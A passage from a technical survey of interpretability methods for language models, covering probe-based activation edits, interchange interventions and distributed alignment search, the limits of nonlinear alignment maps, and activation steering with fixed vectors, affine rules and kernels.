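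Gradient-based edits use an MLP probe and change the activation until the probe predicts the desired value. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) did this for sentence structure and found that probes with several layers produced better edits than a linear probe. Canby and colleagues borrowed three algorithms from research on fooling classifiers. The simplest, FGSM, takes a single step:

h' = h − ε · sign(∇_h L(h, z'))

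where L is the probe's loss for the desired value z'. PGD takes 40 smaller steps and keeps every coordinate within ε of where it began, and AutoAttack combines several attacks under the same limit.

These edits are expressive because the probe is an MLP. With a linear probe of a property with two values, the signs in the formula wouldn't depend on h, so FGSM would add a fixed vector. With an MLP, the signs vary from one activation to the next, so an auditor knows in advance only that no coordinate moves by more than ε.

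### Scores by model and layer

On BERT, the first version of the study found that nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers and linear ones in later layers. BERT is an old model, and it fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 adds GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, and the pattern mostly disappears. The gradient-based edits were more reliable than every linear edit at every layer of every model, except in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, where AlterRep did better. These are the reliability scores at the final layer, with each edit at its best strength:

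| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

AlterRep scores highest on BERT, but on each of the other models at least one method that removes the property instead of rewriting it scores higher. The first version also concluded that rewriting a property is always more reliable than removing it. The table supports this for the gradient-based edits but not for AlterRep.

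Each edit has a setting for its strength: ε for the gradient-based edits, α for AlterRep, and the number of deleted dimensions for INLP and RLACE. Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. The gradient-based edits lost the least selectivity for the completeness they gained, and they lost little until ε became large. INLP and RLACE tended to be selective but incomplete.

Canby and colleagues suggest that models may encode the subject's number nonlinearly in the middle layers. By the final layer, the information that determines the next word has to be linearly readable, because only the output layer remains. The results for Pythia 160M fit this explanation, since all the linear edits are more reliable in its first and last layers than in between. In GPT-2, however, INLP and AlterRep get much worse in the final layer, which the explanation doesn't predict.

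They also checked whether the final-layer edits changed which verb form the model chose. Without an edit, BERT picks the right form 98.6 percent of the time, and the edits that rewrite the subject's number could reverse nearly all of its choices. On Pythia 160M, the gradient-based edits had their largest effect on the verb at values of ε above the most reliable one, where selectivity was much lower. So anyone who tunes an edit by its effect on behaviour will tend to pick one that is too strong.

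### Probes that use the wrong features

All six edits depend on classifiers to locate the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on unrelated features even when the concept's own features classify every example correctly. Suppose the first coordinate encodes a person's profession and the second their gender:

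| Gender | Activation | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| + | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| − | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

The second coordinate alone separates the genders, with the closest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sum of the two coordinates also separates them, with every point √2 from the boundary. Training that maximizes the margin (the distance from the boundary to the closest points) therefore picks the sum, and so does logistic regression if it runs long enough. The probe uses profession even though profession and gender are independent in these data, because the two agree for the points closest to the boundary.

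INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which replaces the first coordinate with half the difference between profession and gender. Before the projection, the output of a profession classifier that read only the first coordinate did not depend on gender, but now it does. For example, two new people at (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same profession, but their first coordinates become −1 and 2.

LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged because the class means here don't differ in profession. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that LEACE and a related projection based on class means remove information in a more targeted way than INLP. So part of the criticism applies to how INLP chooses its directions, not to linear erasure in general.

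Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was negation, marked by words such as "never". INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to fit INLP. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, as they showed on a synthetic dataset where the concept and task labels agreed for 80 percent of examples. When accuracy began to fall, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percent.

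Performance dropped after erasure even though the classifier had never used the concept. This undermines amnesic probing, which takes such a drop as evidence that the model used the concept. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways.

Canby and colleagues give two replies to earlier critics. The first is that the critics tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a concept after its removal, whereas causal probing tests what a frozen model already uses. This doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments. The second is that the critics studied only linear removal. The high scores of the gradient-based edits support this reply, but only for one task and one off-target property. An edit could damage many other properties without lowering its selectivity score.

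### What a validation probe can certify

The four activations in the table are also a problem for validation probes. Profession and gender are already independent there, as Canby and colleagues require, yet a maximum-margin validation probe for gender would still use the sum of the coordinates. If an edit moved the activation at (1, 1) to (−1, 1), changing only the profession, the gender probe would go from the right answer to undecided. Making the labels independent removes one reason for a probe to use the wrong feature, but the geometry of the data can still cause it to do so.

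Gradient-based edits are attacks on one probe, and attacks on one classifier often fool others, so these edits may also fool the validation probe, which is trained to detect the same property. Training the two probes on separate data guards against quirks that the first probe picked up from its particular sentences, but not against features that any such probe would pick up and the model wouldn't use. Canby and colleagues repeated the evaluation on BERT and Pythia 160M with linear validation probes and found nearly the same ranking, so the gradient-based edits' lead doesn't come from using MLPs both to build the edits and to validate them.

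A probe and a model can also use different copies of the same information. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the coordinates carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6 and all of them together 2.7, so most of the information is present twice. If the edit is based on a probe that uses one copy and the model uses the other, the edit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The edit would still appear complete when checked with a validation probe that uses the first copy.

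Tucker and colleagues hid a random share of the coordinates while training probes, so that the probes would use every copy of the information. Edits based on ordinary probes of word depth had little or no effect on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The effect was much larger when they hid 40 percent of the coordinates. A researcher using only an ordinary probe could therefore have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use this information.

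Newer models show the same gap between reading and control. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe could read the property of interest along a single direction, and editing along that direction worked. In BAGEL, a single direction was also informative, but editing along it had no selective effect, and neither did editing along 16 directions.

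### A later test on Llama 3

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measure to the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. They added an edit of their own, HDMI, which needs no probe. On the agreement sentences, the scores were:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
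| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |

Here AlterRep clearly beats the gradient-based edits, as it did on BERT but not on GPT-2 or Pythia. I would not put much weight on this reversal, because the gradient-based edits may have been too strong. Khorasani and colleagues tried three values of ε, from 0.5 to 10, while Canby and colleagues tried 29, starting at 0.005. On twelve other grammatical tasks with the same model, FGSM was more reliable than AlterRep on seven, less reliable on three and tied on two.

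HDMI is also the least expressive edit of the four. It follows the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the desired verb form and the original one. At the final layer those scores are linear in h, so every step is the same, and 30 steps of size 1 amount to

h' = h + 30(w_new − w_old)

where w_new and w_old are the two words' rows in the model's output matrix. This is a fixed vector for each pair of words. The comparison favours HDMI somewhat, because HDMI receives the two verb forms for each sentence and the other edits receive only the desired number.

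By construction, this edit raises the score of "are" relative to "is", whatever the model represents about the subject. Yet the validation probe gives the new subject number an average probability of 0.94. At the final layer, the probe may therefore be detecting the form of the coming verb instead of the subject's number. A high reliability score there is thus weak evidence that an edit has changed how the model represents the subject.

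## Alignment maps trained on the model's outputs

Researchers built most of the edits discussed so far from concept labels and judged them with probes. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, they can instead train an edit on the network's outputs. They compute what the algorithm would output if one of its internal variables had a different value, then train the edit until the network gives the same output. This training rewards any edit that produces that output, even if the network represents nothing like the variable.

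### Interchange interventions

Consider a task with inputs a, b, c and d, where the answer is true if (a = b) = (c = d), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for it computes L = (a = b) and R = (c = d), and then checks whether L = R. An interchange intervention on L runs the algorithm on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base's value of L with the source's:

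| Run | a, b, c, d | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 5, 7 | true | false | false |
| Source | 2, 6, 4, 4 | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's L | – | false | false | true |

If a network follows this algorithm, replacing the part of its activation that represents L should change its answer in the same way. Copying the source's answer would not produce this change, because both ordinary runs output false and the mixed run outputs true.

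In the network, an alignment map φ supplies the coordinates to swap. If z = φ(h) and some coordinates of z stand for L, the edited activation is

h' = φ⁻¹(z_base with L's coordinates taken from z_source)

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer.

These swaps test for causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to an intervention on the network with matching results. In the constructive version, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons. In the distributed version, φ can change the coordinates first. In practice, researchers insert only values of L that come from real inputs, which weakens the requirement.

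Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 as a way to find φ. The researcher decides in advance how many coordinates L gets, freezes the network, and trains φ by gradient descent to minimize

−Σ log p(y | base, swap)

where y is the algorithm's answer after each swap. In the original method, φ is an orthogonal matrix. If the rows of Q are the directions assigned to L, the edit is then

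h' = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base)

The edit replaces the activation's component in one subspace and changes nothing else at that layer. But the loss depends only on the network's answers, so a low loss doesn't show that the chosen directions encode L on ordinary inputs, or that the network uses them to compute its answer.

### A control task for edits

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured how much this training objective contributes when the edit uses just one direction. They built 29 grammatical tasks from pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

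h' = h_base + [v·(h_source − h_base)]v

They found v by several methods, including DAS, taking the weights of a linear probe, and taking the difference in means. They measured an edit's effect as the logarithm of the factor by which it raises the odds of the source's word against the base's word. They trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on 100 others. For each layer, they took the average effect at the token position where it was largest, then averaged these values over layers and tasks.

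Their control task replaces the two correct words with arbitrary ones. If the real task is to switch the model from "he" to "she", the control is to switch it from "dog" to "give". As with Hewitt and Liang's probes, selectivity is the real effect minus the control effect. These are the results for Pythia-1b, an open language model with a billion parameters:

| How they chose the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
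|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| At random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With natural logarithms, an effect of 3.66 means that the odds rise about 39-fold, and 10.74 means about 46,000-fold. Much of the DAS figure has little to do with grammar, because where DAS worked best on the real words, its effect on the arbitrary words averaged at least 7.40. The columns give only this lower bound because Arora and colleagues subtract the control effect at each position before they pick the best position.

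The difference comes from the training objective rather than the function class, because all the edits in the table have the same form and the same number of parameters. Relabelling the outputs leaves the probe's direction unchanged, because the two groups of sentences stay the same, but retraining DAS can find a direction that the later layers turn into "dog" or "give".

This control is milder than assigning each word a random label. An edit still has to read a real difference, such as singular versus plural, from the source activation, and only the output is arbitrary. Low selectivity therefore shows that DAS can connect the grammatical feature to an output that the model would never connect it to, not that DAS missed the feature.

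The probe's lead in selectivity is also overstated. Its selectivity is higher than its effect, which is possible only if the edit pushes the model towards the wrong arbitrary word at some positions. These pushes are accidental, because the probe never saw those words, but choosing the best position afterwards favours positions where they occur. The safer conclusion is that DAS loses its large advantage once the control is subtracted. On the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, DAS was still more selective than the probe (1.84 against 1.38). On the largest, with 6.9 billion, it was less selective than both the probe and the difference in means (2.48 against 3.79 and 2.85).

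DAS can still be useful for finding where a model processes a feature. Arora and colleagues studied how Pythia-1b predicts "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but "some" when the sentence begins with "The". The effect of the first word was strongest at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. DAS and the probe mostly found the same positions, but DAS gave larger effects everywhere, even in an untrained model, so the relative sizes of the effects seem more trustworthy than the absolute ones.

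### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

A nonlinear φ adds freedom of its own. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues states that a map with perfect IIA always exists under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
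4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. Without any intervention, the network always gives the correct answer for the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is much larger than its width, though this seems rare in practice. Under the fifth, "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the task that the network solves, and the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task.

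The proof builds φ in two steps. It first encodes each activation that can occur so that any single coordinate of the code identifies the activation. This is possible because only countably many activations can occur, while each coordinate can take uncountably many values. Any one coordinate is then enough to look up L and every other variable.

A swap produces a code that mixes two inputs. No ordinary activation has such a code, so φ⁻¹ is still undefined there and can be chosen freely. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to send each mixed code to an unused activation for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Unused activations always remain, because small changes to an activation don't change the network's answer, so each answer has a whole region of activations.

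A network with two coordinates and four inputs is enough to show how this works:

| Input | L | R | Activation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | true | false | (−1, 0.2) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | false | true | (−1, 0.3) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | false | false | (1, 0.4) | (4, 4) |

Suppose the rest of the network answers true if the first coordinate of the activation is positive. The network has therefore already compared L with R by this layer, and the later computation only checks a sign. Let the first coordinate of the code be assigned to L and the second be spare. Swapping L from input 3 into input 2 gives the code (3, 2). L and R are now both false, so the algorithm answers true, and we let φ⁻¹(3, 2) = (1, 3.2). Swapping L from input 3 into input 1 should give false, so we let φ⁻¹(3, 1) = (−1, 3.1). The other ten mixtures work the same way.

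Every mixture gets its own activation, so φ is invertible, and its IIA is 100 percent. φ can also be smooth, since only sixteen points matter. The comparison between L and R is stored in φ⁻¹ as a lookup table, but a researcher who saw only the score would wrongly conclude that the layer holds L separately and that later layers compare it with R.

An orthogonal map can't do this. Its edited activation is a sum of one term that depends on the source and one that depends on the base, so the first coordinate has the form u(source) + w(base). Perfect accuracy would require

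u(1) + w(1) > 0 and u(3) + w(2) > 0

u(3) + w(1) < 0 and u(1) + w(2) < 0

The two expressions in the first line have the same sum as the two in the second, so if all four swaps succeeded, that sum would have to be both positive and negative. At most three of them can succeed. The linear map's failure is informative here because the computation after this layer does not combine L and R.

### Maps of increasing capacity

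The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation as it is, and a search picks the neurons to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network, which splits its input into halves x₁ and x₂ and computes

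y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁, so the map is invertible whatever F and G compute. More layers or wider ones give it more capacity.

For the equality task, the network was an MLP with three layers of 16 units, and each of a, b, c and d was a vector of four numbers. The trained network was more than 99 percent accurate. With linear maps, the IIA for L and R fell substantially at the third layer. As the paper defines the network, only a linear readout follows that layer, so the argument from the small example applies, and no linear map can get more than three quarters of the swaps right if all combinations of L and R are equally common. The drop therefore gives some information about where the network makes the comparison. With ten-layer reversible maps, the IIA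 was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparison happens.

On a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy at the first layer, where guessing would give about 50. The test inputs were new random vectors, so the maps could not have succeeded by memorizing inputs. They must have learned something about testing for equality, using activations that still contained the inputs. Simpler maps reached similar accuracy only as the network learned the task.

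A related task is to compute (A and B) or (B and C), where A, B and C are each a test of whether two vectors are equal. It has two natural algorithms, because the formula is equivalent to B and (A or C). The first algorithm has variables for "A and B" and for "B and C", and the second has variables for B and for "A or C". With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, particularly in later layers, where the first scored close to 50 percent. With nonlinear maps, both scored nearly perfectly, so only the linear maps gave evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

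All three kinds of map, including nonlinear ones, stayed near 50 percent on another algorithm for the equality task, which keeps a copy of a and computes the answer from it in a single step. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, so the information about a was still present, but it was hard to extract. At the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with equal values of L and R were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose values differed. The reversible map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99 percent accuracy, but it stayed below 55 percent on the full training set. Real maps have limited capacity, so they can't match every algorithm as the theorem's map can. A low score may therefore mean that the map was too small, even when a suitable one exists.

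The language-model experiments used a task called indirect object identification, in which a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping its value should make the model choose the other name. Sutter and colleagues assigned half of the middle layer's coordinates to this variable and trained each map on a million swaps, in four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

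Only the two larger models learn the task, but the nonlinear maps scored perfectly on random weights at all four sizes. The maps scored lower on the fully trained 31M and 70M models than on their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations become confined to a narrow range of directions late in training, which makes the inputs harder to tell apart. If so, the score depends partly on how well a layer preserves its input, as does a probe's accuracy on random tags.

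The nonlinear maps were also difficult to train. On the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly, so anyone who stopped before the drop would have reported a failure. In a separate test with five copies of the 410M model trained from different starting weights, one copy never learned the task, and the map failed on another copy that had learned it.

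### New names and linear maps

The perfect scores on untrained models came from a test set that reused names from the maps' training data in new sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model, using separate names to train and test the maps. The nonlinear map then failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still reached 100 percent, and the linear map did reasonably well.

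This is the paper's best evidence that we can learn something about a model from a nonlinear map. A map that has memorized how to handle particular names will fail on new ones. The trained model represents sentence structure in a way that carries over to other names, and the map can use that representation. Researchers should probably make it standard to test maps on unseen names, numbers or words whenever the hypothesised algorithm doesn't depend on which ones appear.

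Testing on new names won't detect a map that has learned a general rule. The equality results show that this can happen, since the maps scored over 80 percent on an untrained network even though all the test vectors were new. Passing a test on new names is therefore stronger evidence when the same kind of map fails that test on an untrained model, as it did here. So far this comparison covers only one task and one model size.

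Linear maps also followed the model's ability more closely. The 410M model starts to perform the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task, while the linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

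A linear map that swaps many dimensions can have many free parameters. Choosing 512 directions in the model's 1,024-dimensional activation space means fitting about 262,000 independent numbers. CausalGym found large effects on arbitrary words with just one direction, and a single direction can also work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Linearity rules out some false alignments, such as the one in the four-input example, but a linear map still needs to be checked with a control task and a test on an untrained model.

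### Design constraints in HyperDAS

Another response is to build restrictions into the search. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already done this in *HyperDAS*, where the editor is itself a transformer. HyperDAS takes a description such as "the country of a city" and can read the target model's activations on two prompts, say "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It then chooses which token positions to edit and which directions to swap. If the swap transfers the country, the target model should complete "Vienna is in" with "France".

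The swap itself stays linear. HyperDAS replaces the activation's component in a subspace of 128 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. It adapts this subspace to the request by reflecting a fixed set of directions, using the matrix

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

where a small network computes v from the description and the activations. For a single pair of prompts, an auditor can inspect the chosen subspace as with ordinary DAS. But a different request or prompt can lead to a different subspace and different positions, and a large network makes that choice.

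Sun and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark that scores whether an edit changes the requested attribute and whether it leaves the same entity's other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS could score well on both without finding any attribute, by comparing the requested attribute with the one in the prompt's question and editing only when they match. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the base prompt's question from HyperDAS.

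During training, HyperDAS can blend the activations of several tokens, which makes the choice of positions differentiable. In the final test, each edited token must take its values from a single token of the other prompt. In one comparison, versions trained with no penalty on blending, a moderate penalty and a heavy penalty all scored about 94 percent when blending was allowed. Only the version with the moderate penalty also worked under the stricter rule, a difference that testing only with blending would have missed.

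A further restriction, symmetry, requires an edit to read an attribute from the source and write it to the base at the same kind of position, as it should if the attribute has a definite location. Without this restriction, HyperDAS usually read a city's attributes from the last token of its name and wrote them to the second-to-last. The table gives the average of the two RAVEL scores over five types of entity, and over the four types other than verbs. The baseline is a version of DAS that always edits the last token of the entity's name.

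| Method | All five types | Without verbs |
|---|---|---|
| DAS baseline | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| HyperDAS | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| HyperDAS with symmetry | 76.9 | 80.5 |

Across all five types, symmetry removes nearly all of the improvement over the baseline. Most of this loss comes from verbs, and the symmetric version keeps most of the gain on the other four types. Its success on those four types is harder to attribute to writing information wherever it happens to work. When Sun and colleagues trained one symmetric model on all five types together, the average fell to 54.8, so the restriction also makes training harder.

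These constraints block the shortcuts that their designers thought of. Training still rewards correct outputs, and Sun and colleagues warn that supervised methods of this kind can produce false positives.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

Comparing linear with nonlinear maps does not distinguish suspect nonlinear maps from acceptable ones. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a representation whose coordinates are divided into blocks, each representing one variable of an algorithm. They ask which changes of coordinates, whether linear or nonlinear, preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks.

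A researcher can make any invertible change within each block, even a nonlinear one, and then reorder the coordinates without breaking any abstraction, as long as they keep track of where each block went. Any other change, such as one that mixes information between blocks, breaks at least one abstraction.

Their main example fits the equality task closely. Let x₁ and x₂ be bits that represent L and R, and change the coordinates to

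(y₁, y₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂)

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. Now y₁ records whether L and R differ, which is the opposite of the task's answer. In the old coordinates, setting L to 0 means writing a constant into x₁. In the new ones, it means copying y₂ into y₁, so the value written depends on R. Reading L also requires both coordinates. A layer that holds the answer and R contains the same information as one that holds L and R, but it has no separate part that a researcher could set in order to change L. A flexible alignment map can undo the mixing and still get a perfect IIA.

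The theorem establishes which coordinate changes are safe given a correct abstraction. It doesn't show how to find such an abstraction or how to tell whether a trained map has mixed the blocks. A particular abstraction can remain correct after a change that mixes blocks, so mixing alone doesn't prove a result is wrong.

Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between small autoencoders trained separately on the same synthetic data. Four of the ten recipient models reconstructed the data well enough to be included. Compared with the exact result, the edits had a normalized squared error of about 0.007 in the reference model and 0.009 to 0.012 after the transfer. This suggests that whole blocks can keep their meaning across models even when their internal coordinates differ. However, the autoencoders' architecture matched the way the data were generated, which nobody can arrange for a language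 model.

### Checking more than the output

Another weakness of IIA is that it checks only the answer, while a causal abstraction requires the intermediate variables to match too. Researchers also usually assume, without testing, that the parts of the network they left out of the algorithm are irrelevant. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether more than thirty metrics could tell right explanations from wrong ones. They assembled ten simulated systems with agreed explanations and made versions in which the explanation was wrong.

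Only metrics based on interventions did so reliably, and only if they also intervened on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues propose a metric that does this, the causal abstraction error. For one intervention, the error is

D(value predicted by the explanation, value computed from the system)

where D measures the difference between the two. The metric combines this error over many sampled interventions, including some on the parts that should be irrelevant. It passed every test in the benchmark and could settle on a stable value with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

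This is a better test of a proposed explanation than IIA, but Méloux and colleagues wrote the map from system to explanation by hand for each system. Their benchmark therefore doesn't show that the metric would detect a trained map that does the computation itself. The map in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues also produces the correct intermediate variables when the inserted values come from real inputs.

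In the equality task, the theorem's map would even pass the check on the parts left out. Suppose L and R each have a coordinate at the same layer, and an auditor replaces the spare coordinates of run A with those of run B. This gives the same code as swapping A's values of L and R into run B. The map already sends that code to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, so the spare coordinates appear irrelevant, as the explanation predicts.

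## How steering moves from one fixed vector to kernels and learned flows

Steering means editing a model's internal activations to control what it writes, for example to make its answers more cheerful or less toxic. It needs no hypothesis about the model's algorithm, so researchers can make the edits as flexible as they like. They began by adding one fixed vector, and newer methods let the displacement g(h) − h depend on the activation h in more complicated ways.

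### Adding a difference in means

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes the work that coined the term "steering vector". The term first meant a vector optimized to make a frozen model produce one particular sentence. The researchers then extracted such vectors for positive and negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and steered towards positive sentiment by adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages.

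Researchers now usually average the activations themselves to get the difference-in-means vector v, and apply

h' = h + αv

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) computed v from 72 responses that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 72 that don't. It rescaled v to length 1, so α is the distance every activation moves. An auditor can calculate the effect on any linear probe at that layer without running the model. If the probe's weights are w, its score changes by αw·v on every token. If w·v is 0.3 for a formality probe and α is 10, the score rises by 3. This uniformity is also the main drawback, because text that already expresses the concept gets the same push as text that doesn't.

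### Affine edits

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, adjust the push to the activation. Their method, AcT, gives each coordinate a of the activation its own straight-line rule:

T(a) = ωa + β

a' = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

To fit ω and β, the method records the coordinate's average value in each source text (toxic ones, say) and each target text (non-toxic ones). It sorts both lists from smallest to largest, pairs their values in order, and fits a line by least squares. If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 10, 14 and 18, the line is T(a) = 4a + 6, which reproduces the target values exactly. Adding the difference in means instead would give 13, 14 and 15, which have the right mean but too little spread. The strength λ runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit).

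Many older methods are special cases of this rule. It adds a fixed vector when ω = 1, and it sets the coordinate to a constant when ω = 0 and β equals the target mean.

AcT has two numbers per coordinate, so an auditor can see which coordinates change most and by how much. But when the aim is to remove a behaviour, Rodríguez and colleagues edit only values within the range observed in the source texts. In the example, the full edit turns 3 into 18 but leaves 3.1 unchanged, so an auditor should check inputs near the ends of the range. Developers can also merge the affine rule into the model's linear layers. This saves computation, but an auditor can then inspect only the changed weights because the edit is no longer separate.

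AcT can't act on a concept that appears only in how coordinates combine. In the exclusive-or example, each coordinate is 1 and −1 equally often whether or not the concept is present. The fitted rule is therefore T(a) = a, so AcT leaves every point unchanged, as LEACE does.

Low-rank edits can combine coordinates, but they change only a few directions. The simplest is ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *AxBench*. It uses a single vector w to detect the concept and steer towards it. Each token gets the score h·w, or 0 if that is negative. During training, the edit averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w times this average to every token. If the scores are 0, 3, 1 and 5 and k is 2, the edit adds 4w to every token. An auditor can treat the direction like any fixed vector, but the size of the step at each token depends on the other tokens.

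LoReFT, from *ReFT* (2024), can use several directions and treats reading and writing separately:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying both sides by R gives Rh' = Wh + b. The edit therefore replaces the activation's components along these vectors with Wh + b, and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. With R = (1, 0), W = (0, 2) and b = 1, the activation (5, 3) becomes (7, 3).

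The formula comes from distributed alignment search, which copies these components from the activation on a second input. LoReFT has no second input, so it computes the values using W and b. *ReFT* trains W and b to make the desired output more likely. This objective is close to the one that let alignment search connect grammatical features to arbitrary words, so a low training loss is weak evidence about what the chosen directions represented before the edit.

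An auditor can still learn a lot from the matrices. R defines every direction in which the edit can change the layer's activations, and W determines what the new values depend on. If W = R, the edit adds a fixed vector, and if W and b are zero, it deletes the components along R. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank 4 as a competitive baseline, which requires about 18,400 parameters at width 2,304.

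### Stored examples that pull and push

A fixed vector fails completely if the target activations form two clusters on opposite sides of the source activations, because the means are then equal. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, handle this case by storing the source activations aᵢ and target activations bⱼ. They score an activation x by how much more similar it is to the targets than to the sources:

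Π(x) = meanⱼ k(x, bⱼ) − meanᵢ k(x, aᵢ)

The edit moves x in the direction that raises this score fastest. For the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth, that direction is the gradient

∇Π(x) = (1/σ²) [meanⱼ k(x, bⱼ)(bⱼ − x) − meanᵢ k(x, aᵢ)(aᵢ − x)]

Each target pulls the activation towards itself and each source pushes it away, and both forces fade at long distances. With the linear kernel x·y, the gradient equals the difference in means at every point, so steering with that one fixed vector is a special case.

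Suppose that activations have one dimension, with one source at 0, targets at 2 and −2, and a bandwidth of 1. The difference-in-means vector is zero, so adding it does nothing. At x = 0.2, the similarities to the targets are 0.198 and 0.089, and the similarity to the source is 0.980. The gradient is

½(0.198 × 1.8 − 0.089 × 2.2) + 0.980 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28

At −0.2 it is −0.28 by symmetry. The edit now sends each activation towards the nearer target, but no single direction describes it.

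In their experiments, Abdullaev and colleagues divide the gradient by its length, so that every step has the same length η. With η = 1, the example gives:

| Activation | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.28 | −1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 3 |
| 10 | −5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 |

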